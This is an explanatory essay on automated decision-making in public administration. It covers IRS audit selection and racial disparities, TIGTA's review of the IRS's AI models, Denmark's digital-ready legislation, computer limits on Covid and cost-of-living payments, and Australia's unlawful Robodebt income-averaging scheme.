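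Ranking returns by gain per dollar produced very high estimates, between $18.8bn and $21.1bn, but the real gain would probably be smaller. The estimates use the cost of ordinary audits, many of them done by letter, but count the errors found in much more thorough random audits. A $23 letter about a child's address is unlikely to reveal everything that a line-by-line examination would.

A cut in the audit budget can therefore push an agency towards auditing poorer taxpayers, even if its leaders want the opposite and its statisticians have built a regression model. At the IRS, the audit rate for people earning between $1m and $5m fell from about 8 per cent in 2010 to 2.2 per cent in 2016. Over the decade to 2019, the agency also lost a larger share of its in-person examiners than of those who work by post.

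### Where the low-income audits came from

All these results come from simulations. Black and colleagues did not have the IRS's exact models or full procedures, and their paper does not show that the agency ever selected returns with a random forest classifier like theirs.

The simple classifier is also unlikely to explain the IRS's actual audit pattern. In 2014 the IRS audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than every other income group except people earning nearly $1m. The simple classifier, which is closest to the agency's traditional method, selected more people as income rose, so the spike in low-income audits must have come largely from other decisions.

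The spike consisted mostly of people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, and it almost disappeared when Black and colleagues left out claimants with little or no business income. Elzayn and colleagues trace the high audit rate for this credit to 1997, when Republicans in the House of Representatives and the Clinton administration agreed to preserve its funding in return for stricter enforcement. The IRS introduced the Dependent Database four years later. Elected politicians had therefore asked for more audits of these claimants before the software helped carry out their decision, so this part of the story is goal revision.

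The decline in audits of high earners looks more like drift. Congress cut the IRS's budget, expensive audits fell fastest, and nobody may ever have decided that rich taxpayers deserved less attention. But because a field examination costs more than an audit by letter, audits of high earners would have fallen about as much if clerks had picked every return by hand.

### Race and the choice of which errors to look for

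The study by Elzayn and colleagues in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* concerns a different choice, which is what kind of missing money the IRS tries to find. The researchers asked whether Black taxpayers faced more audits than others. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood.

They then measured the gap in audit rates in two ways. One method splits each taxpayer between the groups, so that a person with a 70 per cent probability of being Black counts as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. This tends to understate the gap because it blurs the two groups. The other method fits a straight line to audit rates plotted against that probability, then compares its two ends. It tends to overstate the gap if people whose names and neighbourhoods suggest they are Black are also audited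 more for other reasons, such as low income. Voter records from North Carolina, in which people had stated their own race, showed both tendencies, so the researchers treated the two estimates as lower and upper bounds.

The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, which attracts audits, but that explains only part of the gap. Among people who claimed the credit, the IRS still audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. Black claimants were also audited at a higher rate than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts.

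Since the selection was largely automatic and did not use race, the researchers looked for a cause in what the system was designed to detect. According to official documents, the Dependent Database is meant to find people who claim refundable credits they don't qualify for. People can also underpay by hiding business income, and the tax lost that way can be far larger than any credit.

To compare these two objectives, the researchers again used random audits and trained models to rank credit claimants. They kept the number of audits the same and changed only the kind of error that the model predicted. These are the audit rates by the first of their two methods:

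| What the ranking looked for | Black claimants | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Predicted missing tax of every kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The model that selected returns for overclaimed credits nearly reproduced the real audit pattern, while the one that selected them for all missing tax reversed it, because the two objectives pick out different mistakes. Black claimants more often listed a child who did not meet the legal tests, which are especially hard to apply to unmarried couples and complicated households. Claimants who weren't Black disproportionately had the largest amounts of hidden business income. The second model also found more missing tax, an average of $10,164 per selected return compared with $5,952 for the first.

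Both models in this comparison were regression models, so replacing a classifier with a regression model would do little for Black claimants if it still counted only overclaimed credits. Black and colleagues showed that predicting an amount is important, and Elzayn and colleagues showed that the choice of amount also matters.

The choice of objective explains only part of the gap. Even ranking returns by the true size of each overclaimed credit produced a gap of only 1.1 percentage points, compared with almost 2 points in reality. The researchers found signs that uneven data accounted for some of the rest. For example, birth records for children claimed by Black taxpayers were more likely to lack the father's details, which made it harder for the system to confirm a father's claim.

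If the IRS looked for all missing tax, the share of selected returns with substantial business income would rise from 3 to 93 per cent, and auditing credit claimants would cost almost ten times as much. The researchers estimate that the extra tax would more than cover this cost, but the IRS would first need more examiners with the right training, or would have to do fewer audits.

There is also a reasonable case for concentrating on credits. An audit before the refund can stop the government from paying a wrongly claimed credit, whereas unpaid business tax has to be collected afterwards. According to Elzayn and colleagues, however, Congress does not require the IRS to put overclaimed credits ahead of other errors. The law calls for a certain number of research audits to measure improper payments, but lets the agency decide how many ordinary audits to do. Politicians asked for strict enforcement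 of the credit, but the agency itself seems to have decided to examine claimants mainly for this kind of error. With its custody database and form letters, it could also pursue this kind most cheaply.

### What the IRS changed

A first version of the study appeared in January 2023. That September, the IRS (2023) told Congress in a letter that its work with the Treasury had confirmed the general findings and that it had begun to change how it chose which credit claims to audit. Danny Werfel, then its commissioner, announced that the agency would substantially reduce mail audits of refundable credits starting in October.

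According to TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), the division that audits Earned Income Tax Credit returns started 183,607 of these audits in fiscal year 2023 and 86,521 in fiscal year 2024, a fall of 53 per cent. Over the same period, its other audits rose from 64,526 to 160,107. The division planned to assign 380 full-time staff to audits of the credit instead of 926.

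Principals and overseers could change the agency's priorities once they had the evidence, which counts against the view that an installed system dictates what its owner does. The division's leaders roughly halved its main line of work within a year, while the Dependent Database was still running. They acted after outside researchers had published figures that the agency's usual measures did not contain and members of Congress had asked for a plan.

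The change appears to have been limited. The division did almost exactly as many audits as before, and nearly all the audits it planned for 2024 were of people with incomes below $400,000. TIGTA saw the drop in credit audits as a sign that the IRS was more likely to obey a Treasury directive not to use new funding to raise audit rates below that income. But the division had mostly replaced audits of one group of taxpayers below $400,000 with audits of another.

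The IRS planned two trials of machine learning alongside its new scoring model for credit returns. The first is meant to compare a model with the Dependent Database at finding claimants who don't qualify for credits. The second uses a model to find doubtful business expenses on credit claimants' returns, which the IRS then checks by mail. It follows up the study's finding about business income and could show whether examiners can handle these cases more cheaply.

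It is less clear how anyone will know whether the changes worked. The IRS told TIGTA that once most of the audits had closed, it would estimate the race of the audited taxpayers and compare the results with the gaps found in earlier studies. It had set no target for reducing those gaps. When it evaluates audit results, it considers the tax assessed, the revenue protected and the no-change rate. A Treasury advisory body, the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee (2024), called the changes promising but could not tell from the available data whether they would reduce the disparities.

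The IRS accepted TIGTA's recommendation to define measures of success and promised to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year. Without such figures, managers could measure precisely any increase in fruitless audits under the new approach but would have very little evidence of any improvement in fairness. They could then gradually undo the change, even if no commissioner decided to reverse it.

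### The inspector general's audit of the AI models

In May 2025, ten days after its report on credit audits, TIGTA published its findings on the AI models the IRS had developed to help choose individual, corporate and partnership returns for audit. Unlike DIF, these models did not learn from past audits. The model for individual returns estimates what each line of a return should be and compares that with what the taxpayer reported. It then passes the three most suspicious items to an examiner, who can ignore them.

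TIGTA found that the IRS had no adequate process for showing whether the models worked better than the old methods or met their objectives. The agency had tested the models before introducing them, including through comparisons with past audits and, for individual returns, a controlled trial. But it lacked a way to check results once the models were in use. The audits of large partnerships had not finished, so they had no results to check. The IRS did estimate one benefit. It had moved 14 employees from screening returns to auditing them, and expected them to bring in about $26m more tax a year.

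In its report, TIGTA, the inspector general for the IRS, calls the no-change rate "a key metric" that the IRS uses to judge selection, and describes audits that result in no change as unproductive and an unnecessary burden on compliant taxpayers. The IRS commissioner had made a similar argument at a congressional hearing in February 2024, saying that AI could reduce the number of such audits. The agency, its inspector general and at least one congressional committee were therefore discussing the models' success in terms of the same measure.

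TIGTA's report acknowledges the larger purpose of audits by repeating the IRS policy on voluntary compliance and citing research which found that audits encourage even people who are never audited to comply. It also suggests that the models take account of how much extra tax an audit might produce. But its specific proposals for checking the models concern the results of completed audits, such as whether an item the model flagged led to a tax adjustment. TIGTA asked the IRS for a plan with "appropriate metrics" but did not say that any of them should cover voluntary compliance.

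The IRS faced a real version of the choice between returns A and B with one of the models, which was designed to select individual returns. In a pilot, it led to more assessed tax per hour of examiners' time than existing methods, but also to a higher no-change rate. TIGTA reports that, for that reason, IRS managers had not decided whether to use it. They would also have had to reconcile it with the Treasury directive on incomes below $400,000.

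This is the most direct evidence from the IRS that a proxy measure can delay a tool that does better by another standard, though it is only one case and still undecided. The managers' hesitation was reasonable, since the tool would have led to audits of more people with correct returns. But the pilot results that TIGTA describes compared the models on two measures of audited returns, so managers could not tell from them which model would do more for voluntary compliance.

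TIGTA's main proposal was to use audit results to improve the models. For instance, if a model kept flagging an item and audits of that item kept producing no extra tax, the IRS could stop the model from flagging it. That would spare some honest taxpayers, but it could also train the model not to flag errors that are hard to prove by the usual methods. TIGTA partly guarded against this by proposing that the IRS also study the productive items that examiners had added themselves. The IRS agreed to use audit results this way if it had enough staff, but it was expecting job cuts at the time.

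Examiners can add items only to returns that someone has already selected. To find out what the selection misses altogether, the IRS needs random audits, like those that made both academic studies possible. Random audits accounted for about 2 per cent of audited returns in 2014. They are slow and deliberately include people nobody suspects, so a manager who had to lower the no-change rate would have good reason to cut them first.

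## Laws rewritten to suit automated processing

The law let the IRS choose which errors to look for, and the agency mostly looked for those its database could find easily. An automated system can also influence the law itself. Suppose a government plans a new benefit and asks the agency that will pay it what its computers can handle. Officials reply that one exception would require data nobody collects, and that a test of "reasonable need" would require caseworkers they don't have. The government drops the exception and replaces the test with an income limit. After a few such exchanges, ministers and their advisers stop suggesting policies they expect the agency to call unworkable, so parliament votes on a narrower range of options.

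The officials' advice is not improper, since a benefit that the agency cannot pay on time helps no one. But such advice makes goal drift harder to detect, because overseers usually judge an agency by comparing its work with the law. If drafters have already fitted the law to the software, the agency will pass that test even when the law leaves out part of what parliament wanted.

### Denmark's agreement of 2018

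Denmark's official policy is to fit laws to computers. In January 2018 nine parties, from the governing liberals and conservatives to the left-wing Red-Green Alliance, agreed that new laws should be "digital by default" from 1 July that year. According to the Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Agreement on digital-ready legislation*, exceptions and vague concepts confused citizens and slowed casework, and careless wording had made several public IT projects late and expensive. The parties added that technology was a means to better service, not an end in itself.

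The legal scholar Gøtze (2024), in *Danish Digital Design and the Gradual Erosion of Technology Neutral Administrative Law*, reads the agreement partly as a reaction to scandals such as EFI, an automated system for collecting tax debts. Putting its failures right cost an estimated 1.5 billion kroner (€200 million). One could have concluded from EFI that the state should buy better software or allow more time to build it. The parties concluded that the laws had to change too, and set out seven principles for drafting them:

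1. Rules should be simple and clear.
2. Citizens should be able to deal with authorities digitally, with alternatives for those who can't.
3. Computers should be able to process cases wholly or partly, which normally requires objective criteria.
4. Authorities should share concepts and reuse each other's data.
5. Authorities should handle data securely.
6. New schemes should use existing public infrastructure, such as the national login.
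7. Authorities should be able to check for fraud and errors by computer.

The principles on automated processing and shared data have the most effect on what a law says. Under the agreement, objective criteria are only for cases that need no professional judgement, so that specialists have more time for harder ones, such as those about a child's welfare. Under the principle on shared data, if the state has no data on the concept a ministry wants to use, the ministry should consider a similar concept for which data exist. For example, a ministry that wants to help families in hardship might define hardship by taxable income, which is in a register, and leave out rent and debts, which may not be.

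Since July 2018, Danish ministries have had to describe in each bill's explanatory notes how authorities will carry it out. The Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Guidance on digital-ready legislation* tells them to say whether the bill follows the principles. If it doesn't, they must explain what the departure protects and why they couldn't protect it while following the principles. A secretariat in the agency comments on drafts, but the ministries decide.

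This means a ministry has to defend keeping a discretionary test but not removing one, since removal follows the principles. Gøtze objects that the notes therefore never record that parliament has rejected a discretionary rule, which makes the closed rule look like the only choice. The guidance does offer some protection, since it includes questions for drafters about whether citizens' rights require professional judgement and whether unusual cases need their own discretionary rule.

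### From "majority of the year" to 250 days

The guidance illustrates an objective criterion by comparing "majority of the year", which officials may have to interpret, with "more than 250 calendar days per year", which anyone can check by counting. The two are not equivalent, because 183 days is already a majority of the year. If a law granted a housing benefit to people who live in their home for the majority of the year, and parliament replaced those words with the 250-day rule, someone who lives there for 200 days a year would no longer qualify.

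| Claimant | "Majority of the year" | "More than 250 days" |
|---|---|---|
| At home for 260 days | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| At home for 200 days, working abroad for the rest | Probably qualifies | Refused |
| At home for 170 days and in hospital for 90 | Qualifies if the caseworker counts the hospital stay | Refused |
| Registered at the address for 300 days but living elsewhere | Refused if the caseworker finds out | Qualifies if the computer relies on the register |

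The first claimant gains from the new rule, because a computer can approve the claim at once and no caseworker can take a stricter view than a colleague in the next town. The agency gains too. The second claimant loses only because of the number, and parliament could avoid that by writing 183 instead of 250. The patient would lose under either number, because only the old wording let an official ask why someone was away. The last claimant shows that an objective rule can produce an error in the citizen's favour if the register is wrong.

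As a compromise, the guidance suggests automating the clear cases and keeping discretion for a "residual group". If 9,000 of 10,000 claimants were at home for either more than 250 days or fewer than 90, a computer could decide those claims and caseworkers could look at the other 1,000, including the patient and the worker abroad. But the agency would have to keep enough experienced caseworkers for a tenth of its former workload, and a finance ministry looking for savings might try to cut their jobs.

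Automation also means that someone must interpret the law earlier. A caseworker can decide whether a hospital counts as a patient's home when the patient applies, but a programmer needs the answer beforehand. Some governments have therefore tried "rules as code", in which drafters write a machine-readable version of a law alongside the text. This can expose gaps in time for parliament to close them before the law passes. If programmers translate the law into code afterwards, they may settle such questions without any legislator knowing there was a choice.

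### What the Danish programme changed

The Danish Agency for Digital Government both runs the programme and evaluated it. Its *Evaluation of the effort to make legislation digital-ready* (2021) found that 9 per cent of the bills ministries sent to the secretariat in the 2018–19 parliamentary session met the principle on automated processing, compared with 31 per cent a year later. More than half of the drafters surveyed said they had changed a bill because of the secretariat's comments, up from about a quarter. These surveys were small, with full answers from 36 drafters and interviews with eight senior officials.

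More bills were evidently suited to automated processing, but the evaluation does not report how many exceptions or discretionary tests ministries removed. Some bills may never have needed such provisions. The case studies are more informative because they show drafters changing the substance of a law to make automation work.

One such law concerned low-emission zones in cities. Cameras could read number plates and check each vehicle against the register, but a plate identifies only the owner, who may not have been driving. To suit the cameras, Parliament made the owner liable for violations unless the driver accepted responsibility. Its aim was still to reduce air pollution, and the agency expected far better compliance than random police checks had achieved.

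Another law dealt with debts that authorities had recorded inconsistently. It allowed the tax ministry to apply standard assumptions to doubtful claims and postponed the date on which those claims would expire. The alternatives were to give up a considerable sum or to check data on several million debts by hand. Some people stayed liable for longer because the state had kept poor records. This change is more troubling than the one for the cameras, although parliament passed both as laws.

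Other findings suggest that computers had less influence over politics than the agreement was meant to give them. Three-quarters of the senior officials said it had not been possible to identify a policy's practical consequences early in the political process. About half said political agreements had followed the principles only to a minor extent or not at all. Parties still struck deals first and left the IT until later.

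Digitaliseringsstyrelsen wanted to change that by bringing the principles into political negotiations. Its later review, *Afdækning af indsatsen for digitaliseringsklar lovgivning* (2025), describes a similar practice already in place at the national labour market agency. When developing a new policy, the labour market agency normally consults Udbetaling Danmark, the authority that pays out many benefits, to test whether the IT systems can handle the policy or whether an alternative would suit them better.

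Options are most likely to disappear unnoticed at this stage, because an idea that officials drop here never gets an explanatory note. The review does not report how often that happens. It notes that two ministries and the association of municipalities have agreed to create templates for documenting these discussions and the costs involved. If parliament sees the completed templates, it can ask about the dropped alternatives.

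The 2025 review also found that ministries adopted about 80 per cent of the secretariat's recommendations, but no ministry was systematically revising laws from before 2018. It proposed paying more attention to how bills affect citizens, including groups that a new digital procedure might affect differently.

### Clear rules and individual cases

The best argument for simple rules is that discretion can also be unfair. Before 2023, each Danish authority decided what information to require from people who wanted to be excused from its online services. Now anyone who is exempt from digital post can ask to be excused on that ground alone. About one in five Danish adults has some difficulty with digital contact, and many of them would probably rather rely on a clear rule than explain an illness or disability to several offices.

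Objective criteria can also get money to people quickly. In 2020 parliament granted 1,000 kroner to everyone who had received certain public benefits that April. Authorities paid 2.2 million people over eight days, and anyone the registers had missed could apply. A test of individual need would have directed the money more precisely but taken much longer.

Gøtze accepts that digital rules can bring faster decisions and more equal treatment, but he objects that they will fit a varied population less well and that mistakes in them are harder to correct. Authorities can adapt a broad standard as they learn from cases, whereas only parliament can change a number in a statute. He also points out that a digital agency under the Finance Ministry now advises on how to draft laws, which reduces the role of the Ministry of Justice and its lawyers.

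His most concrete example is the new property valuation system, which covers about 2.3 million owners. In September 2023 the valuation agency began sending out computer-generated preliminary assessments, many of which were plainly wrong. Owners could not appeal until they received the final assessment, even though the preliminary one could affect their tax bills. The agency could reopen cases on its own initiative, but Gøtze thinks a right of appeal also gives an authority a reason to investigate properly from the start.

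The 2018 guidance had presented this reform as an example of developing a law and its software together. A joint team can make sure that the law and the software match, but that doesn't make the valuations accurate. Parliament's decision to postpone appeals also delayed the complaints that would have shown where the system was going wrong.

An earlier debt-collection bill, quoted in the guidance, involved a similar trade-off. It let the authorities deduct debts from payments they owed a citizen without consulting that person first or looking at their finances. The bill's notes explained that consultation would conflict with automating the deductions. They added that in 2012 the authorities made almost 900,000 deductions, while the tax tribunal decided 132 complaints and upheld four in whole or in part. These figures are weak evidence that the deductions were accurate, because people may not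 complain if the sum is small or they don't know they can. But the notes stated which safeguard legislators were giving up and why, and the bill provided a fast procedure for objecting after a deduction.

Gøtze doesn't count the discretionary rules Denmark has lost, and much of his argument is a prediction. The property case shows that drafters can weaken citizens' rights in order to make a digital system workable, but it can't show how common this is or that the 2018 agreement caused it.

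### New Danish laws for AI

Existing laws often prevent Danish agencies from using AI. Küçüksu and Olsen report in *AI i den offentlige sektor* that the government, municipalities and regions started 40 pilot projects between 2020 and 2022. Of the 22 that had finished, only six went into use. Legal uncertainty was the second most common obstacle, after problems with data. The Danish data protection authority holds that agencies need explicit permission to process personal data with AI, beyond a general power to process it.

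Parliament has given such permission for particular services. For example, KL, the association of Danish municipalities, explains that its members may use AI in employment services to summarise cases, profile citizens and suggest measures, but not to make decisions. *Forslag til Lov om ændring af ældreloven*, a draft bill from the ministry for older people (Ældreministeriet), would let the minister set the rules for AI in elder care. This would be quicker than legislating for each use, but it would move the choice from parliament to a minister.

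In February 2026 the Agency for Digital Government proposed a general bill on AI in public administration, then abandoned it when the government called an election. Küçüksu and Olsen favour such a law because the current patchwork leads municipalities to interpret the same rules differently.

These AI laws authorise a tool without redefining who is entitled to help, so they leave more room for judgement than a 250-day rule does. Still, the pilot projects that went into use mostly involved simpler legal questions and less sensitive data. If that continues, agencies may improve services only where the law is already simple, unless language models prove able to handle complicated rules well.

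### When old computers limit policy

Governments without a programme like Denmark's also fit policies to their computers, often in a hurry. In March 2020 the US Congress added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits, roughly the gap between the average benefit and the average wage. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator who helped negotiate the increase, said his side had wanted to replace each worker's lost pay, but that the Labor Department had warned that the states' old systems couldn't calculate it.

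The flat sum had uneven effects. Someone who had earned $400 a week and received $200 from the state now got $800, twice their old pay. Someone who had earned $1,500 and received $450 now got $1,050, or 70 per cent of their old pay. Several Republican senators proposed capping the total at the worker's previous wage, but the Senate rejected their amendment after debating both incentives and the states' computers. The senators therefore knew what a flat payment would do, and speed was a good reason to choose it when millions of people were losing their jobs.

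That July, Senate Republicans proposed replacing 70 per cent of lost wages after a two-month transition, though state officials warned that many systems would need longer. "Impossible" had meant only that the change couldn't be made within a few weeks. This matters because a legislature that knows how long an option would take can decide whether to wait for it.

British ministers gave a similar explanation in 2022. Benefits had risen by 3.1 per cent in April, when inflation was 9 per cent. In May Rishi Sunak, then chancellor, told Bloomberg that many of the benefit systems allowed an increase only once a year. Yet in 2020 the government had raised Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, by £20 a week within weeks of announcing it. Working Tax Credit, one of the older benefits it was replacing, got an equivalent rise. Others, such as Income Support, did not, partly because their computers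 were harder to change. The limits of these systems therefore could not alone explain why nobody got a mid-year rise in 2022.

Later that month Sunak announced a payment of £650 to about eight million households on means-tested benefits. For many it was worth more than a modest percentage increase, but a single person and a family with four children received the same amount. Parliament could debate the payment but had less chance to judge the alternative, because ministers controlled most of the information about what the systems could do.

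Old software has delayed a Dutch tax reform that the courts made urgent. In December 2021 the Supreme Court ruled against a tax on savings and investments that assumed a return many people had not earned. The government planned to tax actual returns from 2025, then postponed the start several times, eventually to 2028. Ministers cited the tax administration's limited IT capacity, among other reasons. The government kept its goal of taxing actual returns, but for years it continued to tax assumed ones. It revised the assumptions, and in 2024 the court found that this version could also violate taxpayers' rights.

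A flat payment looks the same whether legislators preferred it or believed they had no alternative. Choosing it counts as goal revision if officials told them when a more precise option could be ready and what it would cost, and they still chose the simple one. If they heard only that the computers couldn't handle the more precise option, they didn't make a real choice, even if every member voted in favour.

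They also need a way to change their minds. In 2021 Congress set aside $2 billion to improve the states' unemployment systems, and two years later it took half of it back. That decision will be part of the reason if Congress has to settle for another flat payment in the next recession.

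## Robodebt: automated debt recovery in Australia

Unlike Denmark, which changed a law that didn't suit its computers, Australia's government automated a calculation that the law didn't allow. The scheme, known as Robodebt, claimed at least A$1.763bn in supposed benefit overpayments from about 433,000 people between 2015 and 2019, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment that approved their latest compensation.

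The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, obtained thousands of internal documents and questioned the ministers and officials involved. The case is unusually good evidence of how an institution's working goal shifts, because the documents include what officials wrote to each other while it happened.

### How officers checked overpayments before

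The Department of Human Services paid benefits through its Centrelink service, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law. Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's benefit depended on what they actually earned in each fortnight. The rule's purpose was to help people when they needed it, so someone with no wages in the current fortnight could get support even if they had earned well a few months earlier.

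Claimants reported their wages to Human Services every fortnight, and employers reported a total for each worker to the tax office. Human Services had compared the two sets of figures for years. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the overview of the commission's report, explains that a mismatch used to only start an inquiry. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the claimant. If that didn't explain the difference, the officer required the employer to provide more detailed pay records. The department might raise a debt only after that.

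Officers rarely used income averaging, which means dividing total income evenly over the fortnights in a period. When they did, they usually had the claimant's agreement and other evidence that the pay had been regular.

Under Robodebt, the employer's total became enough to establish a debt. The department sent the claimant a letter about the mismatch and told them to explain it online. If they didn't reply, or if they accepted the employer's figure, the software averaged the total across fortnights. If the average was more than a person could earn in a fortnight before losing benefit, the department concluded that it had overpaid the claimant for that fortnight and tried to recover the excess. It could also add a 10 per cent penalty. The reviews went back about five years, although the department's website had told people to keep their payslips for six months.

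### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13. They report their income correctly throughout. Their employer tells the tax office that it paid them A$26,000 and gives the whole tax year as the period of employment. That total averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year's 26 fortnights.

A simplified example with invented rates shows how this affects the benefit. The full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150.

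| Per fortnight | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit received | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on real earnings | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | A$75 |
| Supposed overpayment | A$0 | A$425 |

The supposed overpayment of A$425 a fortnight adds up to a debt of A$5,525 over 13 fortnights, and the penalty raises it to A$6,077.50. The person owes nothing; averaging has moved half of their wages from the months they worked to the months they did not.

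The same calculation gives the right answer for someone who did earn A$1,000 every fortnight, so officers could sensibly use it once they knew that the pay was steady. It would also have worked in the example if the employer had entered the true dates, since the software would have spread the A$26,000 over only the first 13 fortnights. But employers didn't have to give a period more precise than the tax year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the commission, pointed out on Austaxpolicy, a tax policy site, that students were especially likely to have uneven earnings because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

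Answering the letter did not always help. The person in the example might log in, see the right employer and total of A$26,000, and confirm them. The website gave no warning that the software would then average the figure and raise a debt.

To disprove the debt, claimants would need payslips from years before, perhaps from an employer that had closed or that they had fallen out with. The department had effectively moved the burden of proof from its own officers to the claimants. It also deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online.

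Many people never responded. The department had only old addresses for some former claimants, and about 60 per cent of the 2,600 people in its 2015 pilots did not respond to its attempts to contact them. As in the IRS's mail audits, the department treated a lack of response as if it were evidence against the person. By 27 January 2017, it had used averages to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system.

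This also made the figure that Human Services used to defend itself unreliable. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), Human Services said that about 80 per cent of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had ended in a debt. Critics called the remaining 20 per cent an error rate, which Human Services denied. Neither number measured accuracy, because a person who owed nothing and never opened the letter counted towards the 80 per cent. Each false debt therefore made the department's figure look better.

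### A saving in the budget before the law was settled

The scheme went from an internal idea to a budget measure in less than a year.

| Date | Document or decision | Savings and legal position |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | Minute by the compliance branch of Human Services | Proposed averaging and wrongly stated that the law was no barrier |
| Late 2014 | Legal and policy advice within Social Services | Warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law and could produce wrong debts |
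| 12 February 2015 | Minute from Human Services to ministers | Estimated savings of A$1.2bn and noted advice that the law would have to change |
| 3 March 2015 | Draft proposal for Cabinet | Did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was needed |
| 25 March 2015 | Approval by Cabinet's spending committee | Expected A$1.1bn from 866,857 reviews |
| May 2015 | Federal budget | Expected A$1.7bn over five years from the whole package, mostly from this measure |

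The advice that the law would have to change disappeared from the proposal within two weeks of the minister's approval. Scott Morrison, the social services minister and later prime minister, had signed the February minute on the 20th, agreeing that the two departments should work on the necessary changes. The proposal that went to Cabinet said the method of assessing income would stay the same. The Royal Commission thought it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have believed officials had dropped averaging, since the number of reviews and the savings had barely changed.

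Changing the law would have been difficult, because parliament would have had to alter the basis on which people had received their benefits years earlier. The commission expected that such a bill would have met opposition in parliament and among the public. But a bill would have let legislators decide whether to make the change, as Danish legislators did when they made car owners liable for breaches in low-emission zones.

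The predicted savings also depended on removing staff from the review process, which the Royal Commission found was critical. The 866,857 reviews were the mismatches that the computers had found for three tax years, or about 289,000 a year, more than 14 times as many as officers had been reviewing. If each review had taken an officer as long as before, the department would have needed over 14 times as many officers for this work, and their wages would have used up much of the savings. Once the online system was fully operating, the department sent 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files it had previously reviewed in a year.

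The forecast relied on two weak assumptions. A mismatch doesn't always mean an overpayment, and officers had already reviewed the most suspicious files for each of those years, which had probably yielded most of the money. The department did not properly check either assumption before the government put the savings in the budget.

A forecast like this can cause goal drift because other people begin to rely on it. A finance ministry includes the money in its budget, and a minister who later drops the measure has to explain the shortfall. Human Services had been checking whether each person had received the right amount. After the 2015 budget, its compliance staff had to complete enough reviews and raise enough debts to meet the forecast total.

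The department's response to its own test is the best evidence that accuracy had stopped being the working goal. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95 per cent differed. The comparison doesn't show how large the differences were, and some may have been trivial. An agency trying to pay people correctly would have wanted to know their size, but work on the proposal accelerated instead. The government later extended the scheme to five more tax years, although no one had properly evaluated the pilot.

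### What happened to the warnings

In January 2015 a Social Services official strongly advised against the proposal, and the department sent its concerns to Human Services. Mark Withnell, the manager responsible for this work at Human Services, then removed the words "averaging", "smoothing" and "apportioning" from the draft minute, along with the reference to new legislation. Social Services got a mention of legislation put back, but the minute did not clearly explain why legislation was needed.

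The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they prepared the Cabinet submission. Social Services could also have asked more questions. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary there, told the Royal Commission she had not known that Human Services would go ahead with averaging. The Royal Commission accepted this but concluded that she had avoided enquiring too closely because Human Services resisted her department's advice and the minister wanted the measure.

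Human Services also did not reliably pass bad news up or act on it. After the pilots, officials drafted a brief on the results for Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department, but Withnell decided not to send it. The commission could not tell whether she had been told the results orally or whether staff had been afraid to tell her. In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisor and then more senior managers that the process could not gather the information needed to calculate a debt. She wrote to Campbell herself in January 2017, and the commission found that Campbell failed to engage with her concerns.

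By then newspapers were running many stories about people with plainly wrong debts, and families had begun to link the scheme to suicides. The acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the Royal Commission found that Campbell had officials stop work on the request because the advice might reach the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme.

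Social Services obtained new advice from one of its own lawyers, who wrote that the government could rely on averages "as a last resort" if a person had not provided other information. She cited no statute or case. The department at first withheld its 2014 advice from the Ombudsman. When it handed the advice over, it falsely said that Human Services had since changed the process to address Social Services' concerns. In an April 2017 report, the Ombudsman criticised how the scheme worked but accepted that its rules reflected the law. Ministers cited the report for years as proof that the scheme was legal.

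Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears disputes about benefits, had meanwhile begun to set aside averaged debts. Human Services recalculated the debts in those cases but kept averaging in the rest. It didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other claimants could not easily find out about them. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz advised Social Services in a draft opinion that the method was unlawful. Officials paid the invoice but never asked for a final version, and the government continued to raise averaged debts for another 15 months.

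The savings forecast explains the start of the scheme better than its later years. By 2017 the online system was failing so badly that Human Services had to hire many temporary staff to handle enquiries, and it became clear that the scheme would never reach its savings target, but officials continued to defend it. By then, admitting the mistake would have exposed what they had told Cabinet and the Ombudsman, and the commission inferred that Campbell and others feared the professional consequences. The department's working goal may therefore have shifted again, from meeting the forecast to avoiding discovery, and automation had little to do with that second change.

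### Refunds, settlements and findings of corruption

Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, who owed far less than the government claimed, each took it to the Federal Court in 2019 and forced it to stop relying on averaging alone. The government recalculated Masterton's debt as zero, hoping to end her case before a judge could rule on averaging. Its lawyers had also suggested asking the Solicitor-General, who advised in September that an average could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person's earnings were steady over the relevant dates. In November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averages, and it settled Amato's case with a court declaration to the same effect.

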